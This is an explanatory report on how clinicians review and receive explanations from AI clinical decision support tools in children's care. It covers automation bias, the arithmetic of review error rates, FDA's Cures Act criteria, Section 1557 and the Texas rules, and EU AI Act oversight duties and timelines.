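# Human review and explanation of AI clinical decision support in the care of children

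## What AI decision support does in children's care and what it means to review it

AI clinical decision support is software that uses a statistical or machine-learned model to give a clinician a finding, a risk estimate or a recommendation about a particular patient. In children's care, these tools look for abnormalities on X-rays, monitor newborns' brain activity, warn of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), help to diagnose autism and answer doctors' questions. The clinician decides whether to follow the software's advice. Laws and hospital policies rely heavily on a doctor or nurse to look at the output, notice when it is wrong and correct it before the child is harmed. Whether reviewers actually do this has to be tested, and the answer can differ from one kind of tool to the next.

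### The kinds of tool

The tools in use or under study fall into five rough groups.

| Kind of tool | What goes in | What comes out | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image reader | An X-ray, ultrasound, CT or MRI scan | A suspected finding, or a measurement such as bone age | A radiologist or the treating doctor |
| Continuous monitor | A live signal, such as a newborn's EEG (the electrical activity of the brain) or readings from a glucose sensor | An alarm or a running estimate | The bedside nurse or doctor; at home, the family |
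| Risk alert | Vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the electronic record | A score, or an alert once the score passes a threshold | The nurse or doctor on the ward |
| Diagnostic aid | Questionnaires, video or examination findings that bear on one suspected condition | A result for or against that condition | The clinician who makes the diagnosis |
| Language-model assistant | A typed question, often with details of the case | Free text, such as a list of possible diagnoses or a plan | The clinician who asked |

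Real products do not always fit in one row. The examples in *Transforming Pediatric Care Through AI* are decision rules for children's head and abdominal injuries, models that predict sepsis and chronic lung disease in newborns, and automated screening for autism. *Applications of artificial intelligence in early childhood health management* describes systems for newborn intensive care that help adjust ventilator settings, feeding and antibiotics.

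The groups also differ in how much scrutiny they get before clinicians use them. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, points out that regulators treat diagnostic imaging AI as medical device software, whereas emergency departments often use locally built risk scores that no regulator oversees, and the generative AI in primary care is often an unregulated general-purpose product. Reviewers have to catch more problems when a tool has been checked less beforehand.

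### Why review is different with children

A reviewer compares the tool's output with what is normal for the patient. In children, normal changes with age, so a reading that is ordinary at one age can be alarming at another. A healthy newborn takes about 44 breaths a minute and a healthy two-year-old about 26. The median heart rate rises from 127 beats a minute at birth to 145 at one month, then drops to 113 by the age of two.

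Anatomy also changes with age, and software can fail to account for this. Young children have larger hearts relative to their chests than adults do. Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, trained neural networks on four collections of mostly adult chest X-rays to recognise an abnormally large heart, then ran them on X-rays of healthy children. Among children under 11, the younger the child, the more often the networks classified a healthy heart as enlarged (the correlation with age was −0.93). This held for all four collections, and correcting for differences in image contrast did not fix it. The study is a preprint that covers one condition and tests networks the researchers built instead of products on sale. Still, a paediatric radiologist would probably spot this kind of error at once, while somebody who rarely looks at infants might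 not.

That second sort of reviewer is common. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) cites a national assessment of 4,149 emergency departments. Of those that cared for children, 97% were in non-paediatric facilities, and these handled 83% of children's emergency visits. In a survey of 375 clinicians in such departments, fewer than half felt comfortable caring for a baby under three months old.

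Serious disease is also rarer in children, and it can look much like common minor illnesses. AHRQ gives the example of abdominal pain. In a study of nearly 1,000 primary care patients aged 4 to 18, 9% had at least one acute visit for it within six months, and nearly half of those visits ended with a diagnosis of constipation. Appendicitis can look similar, and clinicians often mistake it for constipation. AHRQ uses the term "frequency gambling" for the habit of assuming the common, harmless explanation, which usually goes uncorrected because most of the children get better anyway. A clinician with that habit may dismiss a correct alarm. Following up a false alarm can also harm the child, since a CT scan adds radiation at an age when it does more long-term damage, and even a blood test can leave a child frightened of the next visit.

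Developers have less data from children than from adults. Erdman and colleagues reviewed 180 public imaging datasets and found usable age information in 117. Children made up 4,558 of the 489,743 patients in those 117 datasets, less than 1%, although they account for about 4% of imaging examinations in seven US health systems. The team estimated that for each image from a child there were 6 adult images in ultrasound, 47 in X-ray and roughly 300 in CT or MRI. A single bone-age dataset supplied 70% of the children's X-rays, and those images are of little use for building a tool that reads chest X-rays. Companies may hold better private data, which the review did not cover. But *Current State and Future of Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Interventional Radiology* notes that even large groups of patients from several hospitals become small once researchers divide them by age, weight and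 disease. The scarcity may also help explain why few tools are labeled for use in children.

An adult can give the doctor a reason to doubt the software by saying that the pain is somewhere else, but with a baby the doctor has to work from what a parent has noticed. Some childhood conditions, including autism and Kawasaki disease (an inflammation of the blood vessels), have no single definitive test that could show whether the doctor or the tool is right. A parent also usually decides whether to accept the resulting plan. *Informed Consent in Decision-Making in Pediatric Practice* (2016), a technical report in *Pediatrics*, describes the standard practice, in which a parent gives permission and the child gives assent (the child's own agreement), with more say as the child matures. A doctor who follows or overrides a tool may therefore have to explain the choice to the same parent who supplied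 much of the evidence.

### Human oversight and the four loops

Human oversight covers all the ways people select, supervise, correct and stop an AI system. The narrower term "human in the loop" means that a person must consider the AI's output before it affects the patient. The typical case in *Clinical AI in Radiology* is a radiologist who reviews and edits the output before it enters the patient's record.

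The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a US professional society for health information specialists, complains that people endorse "human in the loop" widely and define it poorly. AMIA's *Proposed Policy Positions* therefore split the idea into four loops. The document is a draft, which AMIA's *Policy Summit Pre-Reads* offered for discussion at the society's 2026 summit in Washington. A sepsis alert in a children's hospital, as a made-up example, would pass through the loops like this:

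- **Design loop.** Clinicians and patients help to design the tool and refine it through feedback. Nurses might point out that a crying toddler's heart rate will set the alert off.
- **Clinical loop.** The output meets a decision about a patient. This loop settles who receives the alert, how it appears on the screen, and whether the clinician accepts, modifies or overrides it.
- **Governance loop.** The hospital decides which tools to deploy and where, who approves them, what evidence to require and which trade-offs to accept. It might keep the alert out of the newborn unit until somebody has tested it there.
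- **Learning loop.** After deployment, staff monitor accuracy and fairness, look for drift (a change in performance over time), manage updates and answer for the model when it changes.

AMIA includes committees and developers in "human in the loop", though most writers would call their role general oversight. It has a sound reason, which is that having a clinician check the output is not enough because a clinician has only limited information in any one encounter. A colleague who audits a year of sepsis alerts can find that the tool fails in babies under three months, which a nurse who sees three alerts in a week has no way to tell.

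AMIA's *AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible*, a diagram that accompanies the draft, also shows human review as a scale. With a human in the loop, a person reviews the output before anything happens. With a human on the loop, the AI acts independently, and a person supervises and steps in if needed. With a human out of the loop, the AI acts and nobody reviews what it does.

Having a person in the clinical loop guarantees little by itself. Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen, in a commentary summarised by Duke Health's *Comment*, name four conditions for review to protect patients: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. Toro-Tobon shows how the last two can fail with an example from adult-style specialist practice. An endocrinologist sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid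 scan, but the AI flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the output may lead to a needless biopsy. The endocrinologist has the formal power to override it, but doing so means extra documentation, a conversation to reassure the patient, and liability if the software turns out to be right.

### Information about the tool and explanation of the result

A reviewer can use two kinds of information about the software. Tool-level information covers the tool's purpose, intended patients, training data, test results and limits. AMIA's *Responsible AI Integration* recommends labels that state a tool's purpose and the population its training data came from. A result-level explanation describes why the tool gave a particular output for a particular patient, for instance with a coloured overlay on the part of an X-ray that most influenced the result.

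If a label gives a tested age range of 5 to 17, the doctor knows to be wary of any output for a two-year-old, but the label doesn't help with a particular ten-year-old. The overlay may help with the ten-year-old, but it doesn't show whether anyone has tested the tool at that age.

Individual results from older decision support systems needed no separate explanation because the systems ran on explicit rules. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) gives the example of an instruction to order a chest X-ray if the patient has a temperature of at least 38.5 °C and coughs up green sputum. Any doctor can read such a rule and disagree with it. An engineer can trace every calculation in a neural network from input to output, but the calculations give weight to features of the data that have no name in ordinary or medical language, so the trace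 doesn't explain the result to a clinician.

Holm and colleagues also describe a case that shows what a reviewer would want from an explanation. An algorithm that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low risk. These patients did survive more often, because hospitals routinely sent them to intensive care. A doctor who saw only "low risk" would have little to object to, but would probably question the rating if asthma were given as the reason for it.

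### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed the research and noted that decision support mostly improves performance overall, but that researchers often fail to recognise the new errors it introduces. These errors take two forms. In an error of commission, a clinician follows a wrong output, as when a doctor treats a pneumonia that the software has mistakenly reported. In an error of omission, a clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt, as when a nurse does not look for sepsis because no alert has fired.

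*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured both forms in an experiment on prescribing in general. When the alerts were correct, participants made 58.8% fewer prescribing errors than a control group without decision support. When the alerts were incorrect, they made 86.6% more. When the software gave no alert, participants missed more of the dangerous prescriptions than the control group did, so it seems that having the software made them look less carefully.

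According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, researchers have reported that automation bias is strongest when the machine calls a case normal, and that people catch the fewest errors when the system is usually reliable, when they are juggling tasks and when their shift is nearly over. The first condition matters a good deal in paediatrics, where most children have no serious disease and "normal" is the usual answer. Holm and colleagues add that a junior doctor who has heard that the system outperforms the average specialist may feel that overruling it is like overruling a senior colleague on the telephone. They say there are various ways to reduce automation bias but no reliable way to remove it.

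### The arithmetic of review

Three measures describe the accuracy of a tool that gives a yes-or-no output. Sensitivity is the share of children with the condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of children without the condition whom the tool does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged children who have the condition, and it depends on how common the condition is.

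Suppose a tool has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. Some tools for young patients perform about that well. *Telemedicine in pediatrics* cites a model that predicts low blood sugar in young patients with type 1 diabetes, with sensitivities above 91% and specificities above 90%. If 100 of 1,000 children have the condition a tool looks for, the tool flags 90 of them and also 90 of the 900 without it, so its positive predictive value is 50%. If only 10 have the condition, the tool flags 9 of them and 99 of the other 990. The positive predictive value falls to about 8%, and the reviewer sees eleven false alarms for every true one.

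In both groups the tool gives 100 wrong outputs in 1,000. What remains after review depends on two properties of the reviewer. The catch rate, c, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. The wrongful override rate, w, is the share of right outputs that the reviewer replaces with a wrong decision. If e is the system's own error rate, then

final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

The first term counts the tool's errors that the reviewer leaves uncorrected, and the second counts the errors that the reviewer adds. If the tool is wrong for 100 of 1,000 children, a reviewer with c = 60% and w = 2% leaves 40 of those errors in place and changes 18 of the 900 right outputs to wrong ones, for a total of 58 errors. A reviewer with c = 20% and w = 10% leaves 80 errors and adds 90, for a total of 170, which is more than the 100 the tool makes alone.

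Review lowers the error rate only if ec exceeds (1 − e)w, where e is the tool's error rate, c is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer catches, and w is the share of right outputs the reviewer wrongly overrides. At an error rate of 10%, the catch rate must be more than nine times the wrongful override rate. At 2% it must be more than 49 times as high, so a reviewer who wrongly overrides just 2% of right outputs would have to catch over 98% of the wrong ones to lower the error rate. A more accurate tool is therefore harder for a reviewer to improve on. A reviewer who is equally sceptical of all outputs, and so overrides at random, has c equal to w and raises the error rate whenever the tool is right more than half the time. By this arithmetic, only some reviewers make decision support lower risk than an autonomous system, although according to AMIA's draft people generally see clinician-mediated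 support that way.

The formula fits yes-or-no outputs, where rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one. But a doctor who rejects a language model's wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one. The formula also only compares the tool's results with and without human review, but a hospital would want to know how well clinicians do without the tool, which the prescribing experiment measured.

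It also counts every error equally, which can hide the most serious ones. In the group where 10 of 1,000 children are ill, the tool's 100 errors are 99 false alarms and one missed child. Suppose the reviewer with the good figures, c = 60% and w = 2%, catches 60 of the false alarms but not the missed child. Suppose the reviewer's 18 wrongful overrides include all nine true alarms, dismissed because the reviewer has grown used to false ones. The other nine are well children whom the tool correctly left unflagged but the reviewer judges to be ill. The error rate then falls from 10% to 5.8%, but all ten sick children go undetected.

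## United States rules on human review

The main federal rule on clinician review in the United States is in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, partly on condition that a health professional can check the basis for its recommendations. The rule does not specify what share of the software's errors clinicians must catch. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that remains within the definition, and the developer may need FDA clearance or approval before selling it. Software outside the definition can be used on a children's ward without FDA having examined it.

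### The four criteria

The exclusion is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Software has to meet all four criteria:

1. The input criterion: the software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that records measurements from the body.
2. The medical-information criterion: it displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as a clinical guideline.
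3. The recommendation criterion: it supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. The independent-review criterion: it enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, and the developer does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

Congress also allowed the health secretary to return an exempt function to device status if the secretary finds that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The secretary must first give notice and hold a comment period.

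*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how FDA interprets the criteria. This guidance, dated 29 January, replaced a version dated 6 January. It is not binding, and developers may satisfy the statute in other ways. But FDA decides which products to take action against, so its interpretation largely determines what developers can sell without FDA review.

FDA reads the input criterion broadly. Medical images include X-rays and scans, as well as pictures taken for other reasons if the software analyses them for a medical purpose. An autism aid that analyses home videos would therefore probably be a device. A pattern means repeated measurements, such as the stream of readings from a glucose sensor, whereas a single blood glucose result from the laboratory counts as medical information. Vital signs from separate visits are generally not a pattern, but FDA treats hourly heart rate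 and oxygen readings as one.

Under the recommendation criterion, software may offer a list of options and rank them. It does not meet the criterion if it gives a specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive, or if the developer intends it to replace or direct the professional's judgment.

### What the clinician has to be able to check

To meet the independent-review criterion, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling cover the following:

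- Purpose: what the software is for, which professionals should use it, and on which patients.
- Inputs: what medical information it needs, how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good the data must be.
- Algorithm: in plain language, the general approach behind the recommendations, such as an expert panel, a statistical model or machine learning.
- Data: what the developers relied on, so that the professional can judge whether the data represent his or her own patients, and whether the developers followed good practice, for instance by keeping separate datasets for development and validation.
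- Validation: the results of clinical studies, with any groups in which performance varies widely or nobody has tested it.
- The individual patient: the relevant facts about this patient and what remains unknown, such as a missing, corrupted or unexpected value.

All but the last are tool-level information. The last comes close to a result-level explanation, and FDA adds that professionals benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching entries in the record to the criteria in a guideline. FDA does not prescribe a technique for showing this. It says recommendations should rest on information whose meaning the professional can be expected to understand, even if the software is complex or proprietary. A neural network that uses ordinary laboratory values could satisfy this. FDA does not settle the harder question of whether a clinician could follow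 how the network got from those values to its recommendation.

A paediatrician would look first at the intended patients and the validation results. If the developer tested the software only on adults, the label should show this. FDA lists disease, collection site, sex and ethnicity among the characteristics by which a professional might judge the data, but not age. Age would fall under "relevant sub-groups", so the developer has to think of including it.

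Two of FDA's examples show roughly how much disclosure is enough. Software that suggests treatments for end-stage kidney disease passes because the developer names the guidelines, describes how the algorithm works and how it was validated, shows how the patient's data match the guidelines' criteria, and flags any expected information missing from the record. Software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails because the developer did not adequately disclose which information the software takes from the record, and gave no details on whether the development and validation data were independent or on the key variables behind each recommendation. It fails even though the developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and stated its purpose, and its users have time and training to assess the studies behind it.

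FDA does not accept that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can meet the independent-review criterion, however good its disclosure, because the professional is unlikely to have time for the review. It also cites automation bias, which it says grows when a situation demands urgent action because users cannot adequately consider other information. This reasoning is plausible, but FDA's only reference for it is a 2004 aerospace conference paper.

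### A condition for exemption

None of this creates a general duty to explain. A developer who wants to keep an algorithm secret can do so under this section by accepting device regulation. The criterion gives a doctor no right to an explanation from software that FDA regulates as a device, and it doesn't require the doctor to read the explanation that exempt software provides. FDA says some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their design meets the criterion, but it does not ask them to measure how many wrong recommendations reviewers catch, so a developer could disclose everything on the list and still have users who accept nearly every error.

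The exemption therefore covers software that a clinician has a fair chance of checking, and much of what children's hospitals use falls outside it. Image readers and newborn EEG monitors don't qualify because they analyze medical images or signals, and sepsis alarms don't qualify because they are urgent. FDA scrutiny of these products is supposed to make up for some of what the clinician cannot check. Separate transparency rules apply to device labels and health-record software.

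Software for parents is also outside the exemption. FDA defines a health professional as someone licensed, registered or certified by a state or other governing body to give care. Nurses, pharmacists and psychologists qualify, but a parent doesn't, even after ten years of managing a child's diabetes. Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers therefore meets the definition of a device, even if it explains them well. One of FDA's examples is a calculator that tells a diabetic patient how much insulin to take. It is a device because the user is not a professional and the decision is urgent, and the same would be true if a parent used it for a child.

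Under its other policies, FDA does not enforce device requirements for some low-risk software that counts as a device, which may include symptom checkers for families. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the drafts before the 2022 guidance proposed similar leniency for certain consumer tools, but FDA left it out of both the 2022 and 2026 versions. In January 2026, FDA was planning to revise its policy on mobile medical apps during the fiscal year, which might clarify which software is exempt from enforcement.

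### What changed from the 2022 guidance

In 2022 FDA treated software as a device if it gave one answer instead of a list of options. Developers complained that they would have to pad the list even when only one option made sense. FDA still holds that a specific output fails the recommendation criterion, but it now says it will use enforcement discretion, meaning it will not enforce the device rules, where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples include software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, and software that names a single diagnosis when the alternatives are very unlikely. FDA does not say how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate.

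Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in their criterion-by-criterion comparison of the two versions, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that FDA also deleted a 2022 statement under which any risk score for a specific disease failed the recommendation criterion. FDA now lists a score for future cardiovascular events among the tools it will not oversee, but a score for such events in the next 24 hours remains under its oversight. Gonzalez and Newberger say it isn't clear which time frames between those two would be acceptable.

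FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias and urgency from the recommendation criterion to the independent-review criterion, and it relaxed what it expects developers to disclose. In the 2022 guidance, FDA asked for the algorithm's logic or methods. It now asks for a summary of the general approach, in as much detail as suits the user, and says the summary "could include" the logic or methods. It also tells developers to put the most decision-relevant information first and avoid overloading the reader.

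FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said the revision would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Lawyers disagree about how much it deregulates. The law firm Sheppard Mullin, in *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026), describes a significant shift and argues that dropping automation bias and urgency from the recommendation criterion lets developers sell more products without device regulation. Covington finds no fundamental deregulatory shift, since FDA kept most of its policies and did not change its interpretation of the statute. Polsinelli's article in the National Law Review, *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), takes a middle position, that FDA has eased enforcement but within limits that may disappoint developers.

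Covington has the better argument on urgency. Software must meet all four criteria, so an urgent tool that fails independent review is a device whether or not it also fails the recommendation criterion. Gonzalez and Newberger likewise conclude that the move changes nothing in practice. Polsinelli's lawyers had noticed leftover wording about urgency under the recommendation criterion and wondered if it was an oversight. It seems to have been, because the 29 January revision made only a minor correction, deleting such a reference. FDA's examples of urgent tools still cite both criteria.

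The deregulation reading is stronger for single recommendations and risk scores. The law's meaning hasn't changed for them, but their developers can now go to market without FDA's review. FDA can withdraw that policy without changing its interpretation of the law. Gonzalez and Newberger think FDA has at times been too strict with low-risk software, but they also ask whether it has put innovation ahead of safety, because a risk score that hasn't been properly validated may harm patients. If FDA hasn't reviewed a score, the clinician may be the only person who asks whether it works in three-year-olds. Looser disclosure could help, because a busy doctor is more likely to read a short label than a long one, but it also gives the developer more room to leave out details that would have shown that the software was poorly tested in children.

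The status of language-model assistants is uncertain. FDA mentions AI only in passing, as one of several methods a developer might disclose, and Covington notes that the agency does not address how chatbots for clinicians could meet the criteria. An assistant that suggests several diagnoses from typed symptoms resembles one of FDA's permitted examples. It would still have to show the clinician the basis for its suggestions, and it would not meet the criteria if its developer intended it for emergencies.

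### Four tools for children

Only one of FDA's examples mentions children. It describes software that analyses spectroscopy data (measurements of how a sample interacts with light) from spinal fluid to diagnose tuberculous or viral meningitis in children. FDA calls the software a device because it analyses a signal and gives a specific diagnosis. This reasoning does not depend on the children's ages, and the criteria do not distinguish between children and adults.

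The table applies the criteria to four other tools. FDA's examples include close equivalents of the asthma list and the sepsis alert, and the results for the other two tools follow from FDA's reasoning.

| Tool | Inputs | Medical information | Recommendation to a professional | Independent review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline-based list of asthma treatments | Passes: diagnosis and age from the record | Passes | Passes: a list of options | Passes if the developer discloses enough | Not a device |
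| Sepsis alert | Passes with isolated readings, fails with hourly ones | Same as for inputs | Fails: an alarm is a specific output | Fails: too urgent | Device |
| Bone-age reader | Fails: analyses an X-ray | Fails: an image is not medical information in this sense | Probably fails: gives one specific result | No need to decide | Device |
| Fever adviser for parents | Passes: a typed temperature and symptoms | Passes if it follows accepted sources | Fails: the user is a parent | Fails: no professional reviews the advice | Device |

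Whether the asthma list counts as a device depends partly on what its developer discloses. If the list were for children aged 5 to 11 at routine appointments, the developer would have to state that age range, name the guideline and its date, and describe any testing in the age group. For each child, the software would show which entries in the record led to each option and flag missing information, such as the child's current inhaler. The doctor could then compare the list with the guideline. If the developer adapted the software to choose treatment during a severe attack, it would become a device, because the doctor would have no time to make that comparison. It would also become a device if it analysed continuous readings from a sensor on the child's chest.

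The sepsis alert would still be a device even if the screen listed every abnormal value and the age-specific limit it had crossed, because the alert supports an urgent decision and FDA treats that as enough to rule out an exemption. However, FDA may not have reviewed a product that is legally a device. Practice can differ widely from the legal classification, as with the unregulated risk scores that Toro-Tobon describes in emergency departments.

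Whether bone-age software can qualify for the exemption depends on who reads the image. Software that estimates the maturity of a child's skeleton from a hand X-ray does not qualify, because FDA counts making measurements on an image as analysing it. If a radiologist reads the X-ray and reports the bone age, software that uses the report to list follow-up options for a child who is growing slowly works from medical information and can qualify. FDA gives a similar example, in which software uses a radiologist's report of low bone density to suggest follow-up.

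Suppose the fever adviser asks for the child's age, temperature and symptoms, then suggests home care, an appointment or the emergency department. Its developer might move it closer to exemption by selling it to nurses who answer calls from parents, because the users would then be professionals. But a fever in a baby a few weeks old can be an emergency, so the nurses' version could still be denied exemption because it informs urgent decisions. An instruction to go to hospital immediately also looks more like a directive than an option. A version limited to older children with mild symptoms would have a better chance.

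### Age discrimination and decision tools

The Cures Act criteria apply to software and, through it, to developers, while a separate federal rule applies to the hospitals and clinics that use the tools. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) extended its regulations under that section to decision tools, in 45 CFR 92.210. *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, defines a "patient care decision support tool" as any automated or non-automated tool that a covered organisation uses to support clinical decisions. The rule applies whether or not FDA would call the tool a device. Even a paper flowchart for triage counts, as the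 law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care Decision Support Tools*.

A covered organisation must not discriminate through its use of such tools. It also has an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure age or another protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. Organisations had until 1 May 2025, 300 days from 5 July 2024, to comply with the duties to identify these tools and reduce the risk (McDermott Will & Schulte, *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools, anti-discrimination compliance*, 2025).

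The duty to identify tools by their inputs works poorly in children's care. Most good paediatric tools use age as an input, so a children's hospital would have to list much of its software. A tool without an age input may be more dangerous, as with the heart-size networks that Erdman and colleagues tested, yet it arguably falls outside the duty to identify and mitigate. The general ban still applies, but someone would have to establish that using an adult-trained tool on infants is age discrimination.

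HHS lets each organisation choose its method of mitigation. A hospital might restrict a tool to the age groups it was tested on, or ask a paediatric specialist to confirm its results in infants. The duty to make reasonable efforts doesn't specifically require a clinician to review each output or the software to explain it.

The rule was in the federal code in mid-July 2026, and two later changes leave it in place. On 24 July, HHS removed liability for disparate impact (harm to a protected group without intent to discriminate) from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. According to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026), the change is limited to Title VI, which covers race, colour and national origin. A separate statute, the Age Discrimination Act, covers age. However, the president's order behind such changes seeks to end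 disparate-impact liability in all contexts as far as possible, so the age provisions may not last. Under the second change, from 28 December 2026, health-record software will no longer have to support standard background facts about decision tools to receive federal certification. The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) advises developers of predictive tools to check their remaining obligations under FDA requirements and nondiscrimination laws.

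### A state duty to review

Texas makes the clinician responsible for review. Senate Bill 1188, in effect since September 2025, allows health care practitioners to use AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations, but they must act within the scope of their licences, review all records created with AI in a manner consistent with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records, and tell patients about the use of AI. The legislature's next regular session does not open until January 2027, so these requirements are likely to remain unchanged through December 2026.

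The Texas duty applies where the federal exemption does not. A radiologist in Houston who uses a bone-age reader has to review the record it creates, although the reader is a device and the Cures Act criteria do not require its developer to give the radiologist an explanation. The duty concerns records, so a radiologist who reads the AI's report, finds it complete and signs it has reviewed the record, but may still have missed that the bone age is wrong by two years.

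## European and British rules on oversight and explanation

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires human oversight of every "high-risk" AI system, a class that includes most AI clinical decision support. In the United States, software can be exempt from device regulation if a clinician can check it. The EU instead adds oversight duties to device regulation, but most of these duties do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028. Until then, families depend largely on data-protection law, which limits the decisions a computer may make alone, and on national rules such as those in France and Italy. The UK has its own data-protection law and no counterpart to the AI Act.

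### How a tool becomes high-risk

Most medical tools become high-risk through product law. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires this assessment for nearly all software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. A bone-age reader and a sepsis alert would both qualify. A machine-learning tool that lists asthma treatments would probably qualify too, even if it falls outside FDA regulation. The classification does not depend on whether the doctor can check the basis for the list.

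Article 6(1) may not cover tools that hospitals build for their own patients. It seems to apply only to devices that need outside assessment, and device law exempts in-house devices from that assessment under certain conditions. Locally built risk scores, like those Toro-Tobon describes in emergency departments, could therefore fall outside Article 6(1).

They would still be high-risk if they were used for emergency triage, which is on Annex III's separate list of sensitive uses. Point 5(d), reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" and systems that classify emergency calls or dispatch ambulances. A developer can sometimes argue that a listed tool is not high-risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work. But the text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III* shows that this exception never applies to a system that profiles people.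 Profiling includes automated evaluation of a person's health, so a score based on a child's vital signs would almost certainly remain high-risk.

Annex III also covers some tools that decide who can use public services. In the European Commission's examples, software that checks whether people are eligible for preventive screening before inviting them is high-risk, while software that only identifies people who need preventive care generally falls outside that entry. A city's AI tool for inviting children to hearing tests could fall inside or outside that entry, depending on whether it checks eligibility.

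In May 2026 the European Commission consulted on its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which cover how to apply these categories. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the draft allows several linked AI systems to count as one, so a single triage module could make a whole emergency department package high-risk.

General-purpose chatbots usually stay outside both categories, because classification depends on what the developer says the product is for. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the definition of this "intended purpose" covers instructions, sales materials and technical documents. But a hospital that sets up a chatbot to triage children may become the "provider", the Act's term for the developer, and take on the developer's duties. The original developer would then have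 to give the hospital information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

### The new dates and the proposal on medical devices

In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk through product law.

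An emergency triage tool can be both a medical device and a high-risk system under Annex III. Under the Omnibus, the developer of such a tool should follow the assessment procedure in device law, but the Omnibus does not specify which date applies. IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*, a commentary on an earlier draft, notes that the Annex III date may cover some medical devices. A cautious developer would therefore aim to comply by December 2027, the Annex III date.

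A developer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those made for public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The exemption could discourage improvements for children, because a company that redesigned an adult X-ray reader to work on toddlers might lose it while competitors with unchanged products kept theirs.

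The larger uncertainty was whether the Act would continue to apply directly to medical devices. On 16 December 2025 the European Commission published its *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025), which would move the device regulations from Section A of the Act's Annex I to Section B. The high-risk requirements do not apply to products in Section B unless the Commission adds them through further legislation, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. The law firm Gleiss Lutz notes that the Commission would have to take those requirements into account in such legislation, but devices could be free of them in the meantime.

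Medical devices remain in Section A. Gleiss Lutz reports that Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on this on 7 May 2026. The final Omnibus moved only machinery. The December proposal is separate legislation, which the Omnibus does not withdraw. Parliament and the Council decide on it on an equal footing (European Parliament, 2025). Before the Omnibus became law, Taylor Wessing predicted in *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) that the argument over overlapping rules would continue in the debate on that proposal.

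The Omnibus also gives the Commission a more limited way to reduce the overlap. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where device law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, so that developers can skip the duplicate requirements. This power covers risk management, instructions for use and human oversight, but not the hospital's duties under Article 26. The Commission could therefore reduce the developer's duties without reducing the hospital's.

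### What developers must do

Article 9 of the EU AI Act (European Commission online edition) requires developers to manage a tool's risks throughout its life. They must identify what could go wrong in normal use and foreseeable misuse, reduce the risks through design where they can, and tell users about those that remain. Before selling the tool, they must test it against measures and thresholds they set in advance.

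Article 9(9) requires developers to consider whether a tool, given its intended purpose, is likely to have an adverse impact on people under 18. It does not require them to test the tool on a minimum number of children or publish results by age. The developer of an X-ray reader for adults would find it hard to justify ignoring the provision if general emergency departments were likely to use the reader on 12-year-olds, because Article 9 also covers foreseeable misuse. If the reader misclassified young children's healthy hearts as enlarged, as the networks tested by Erdman and colleagues did, the developer could make it reject images from young children, or at least warn against using it on them.

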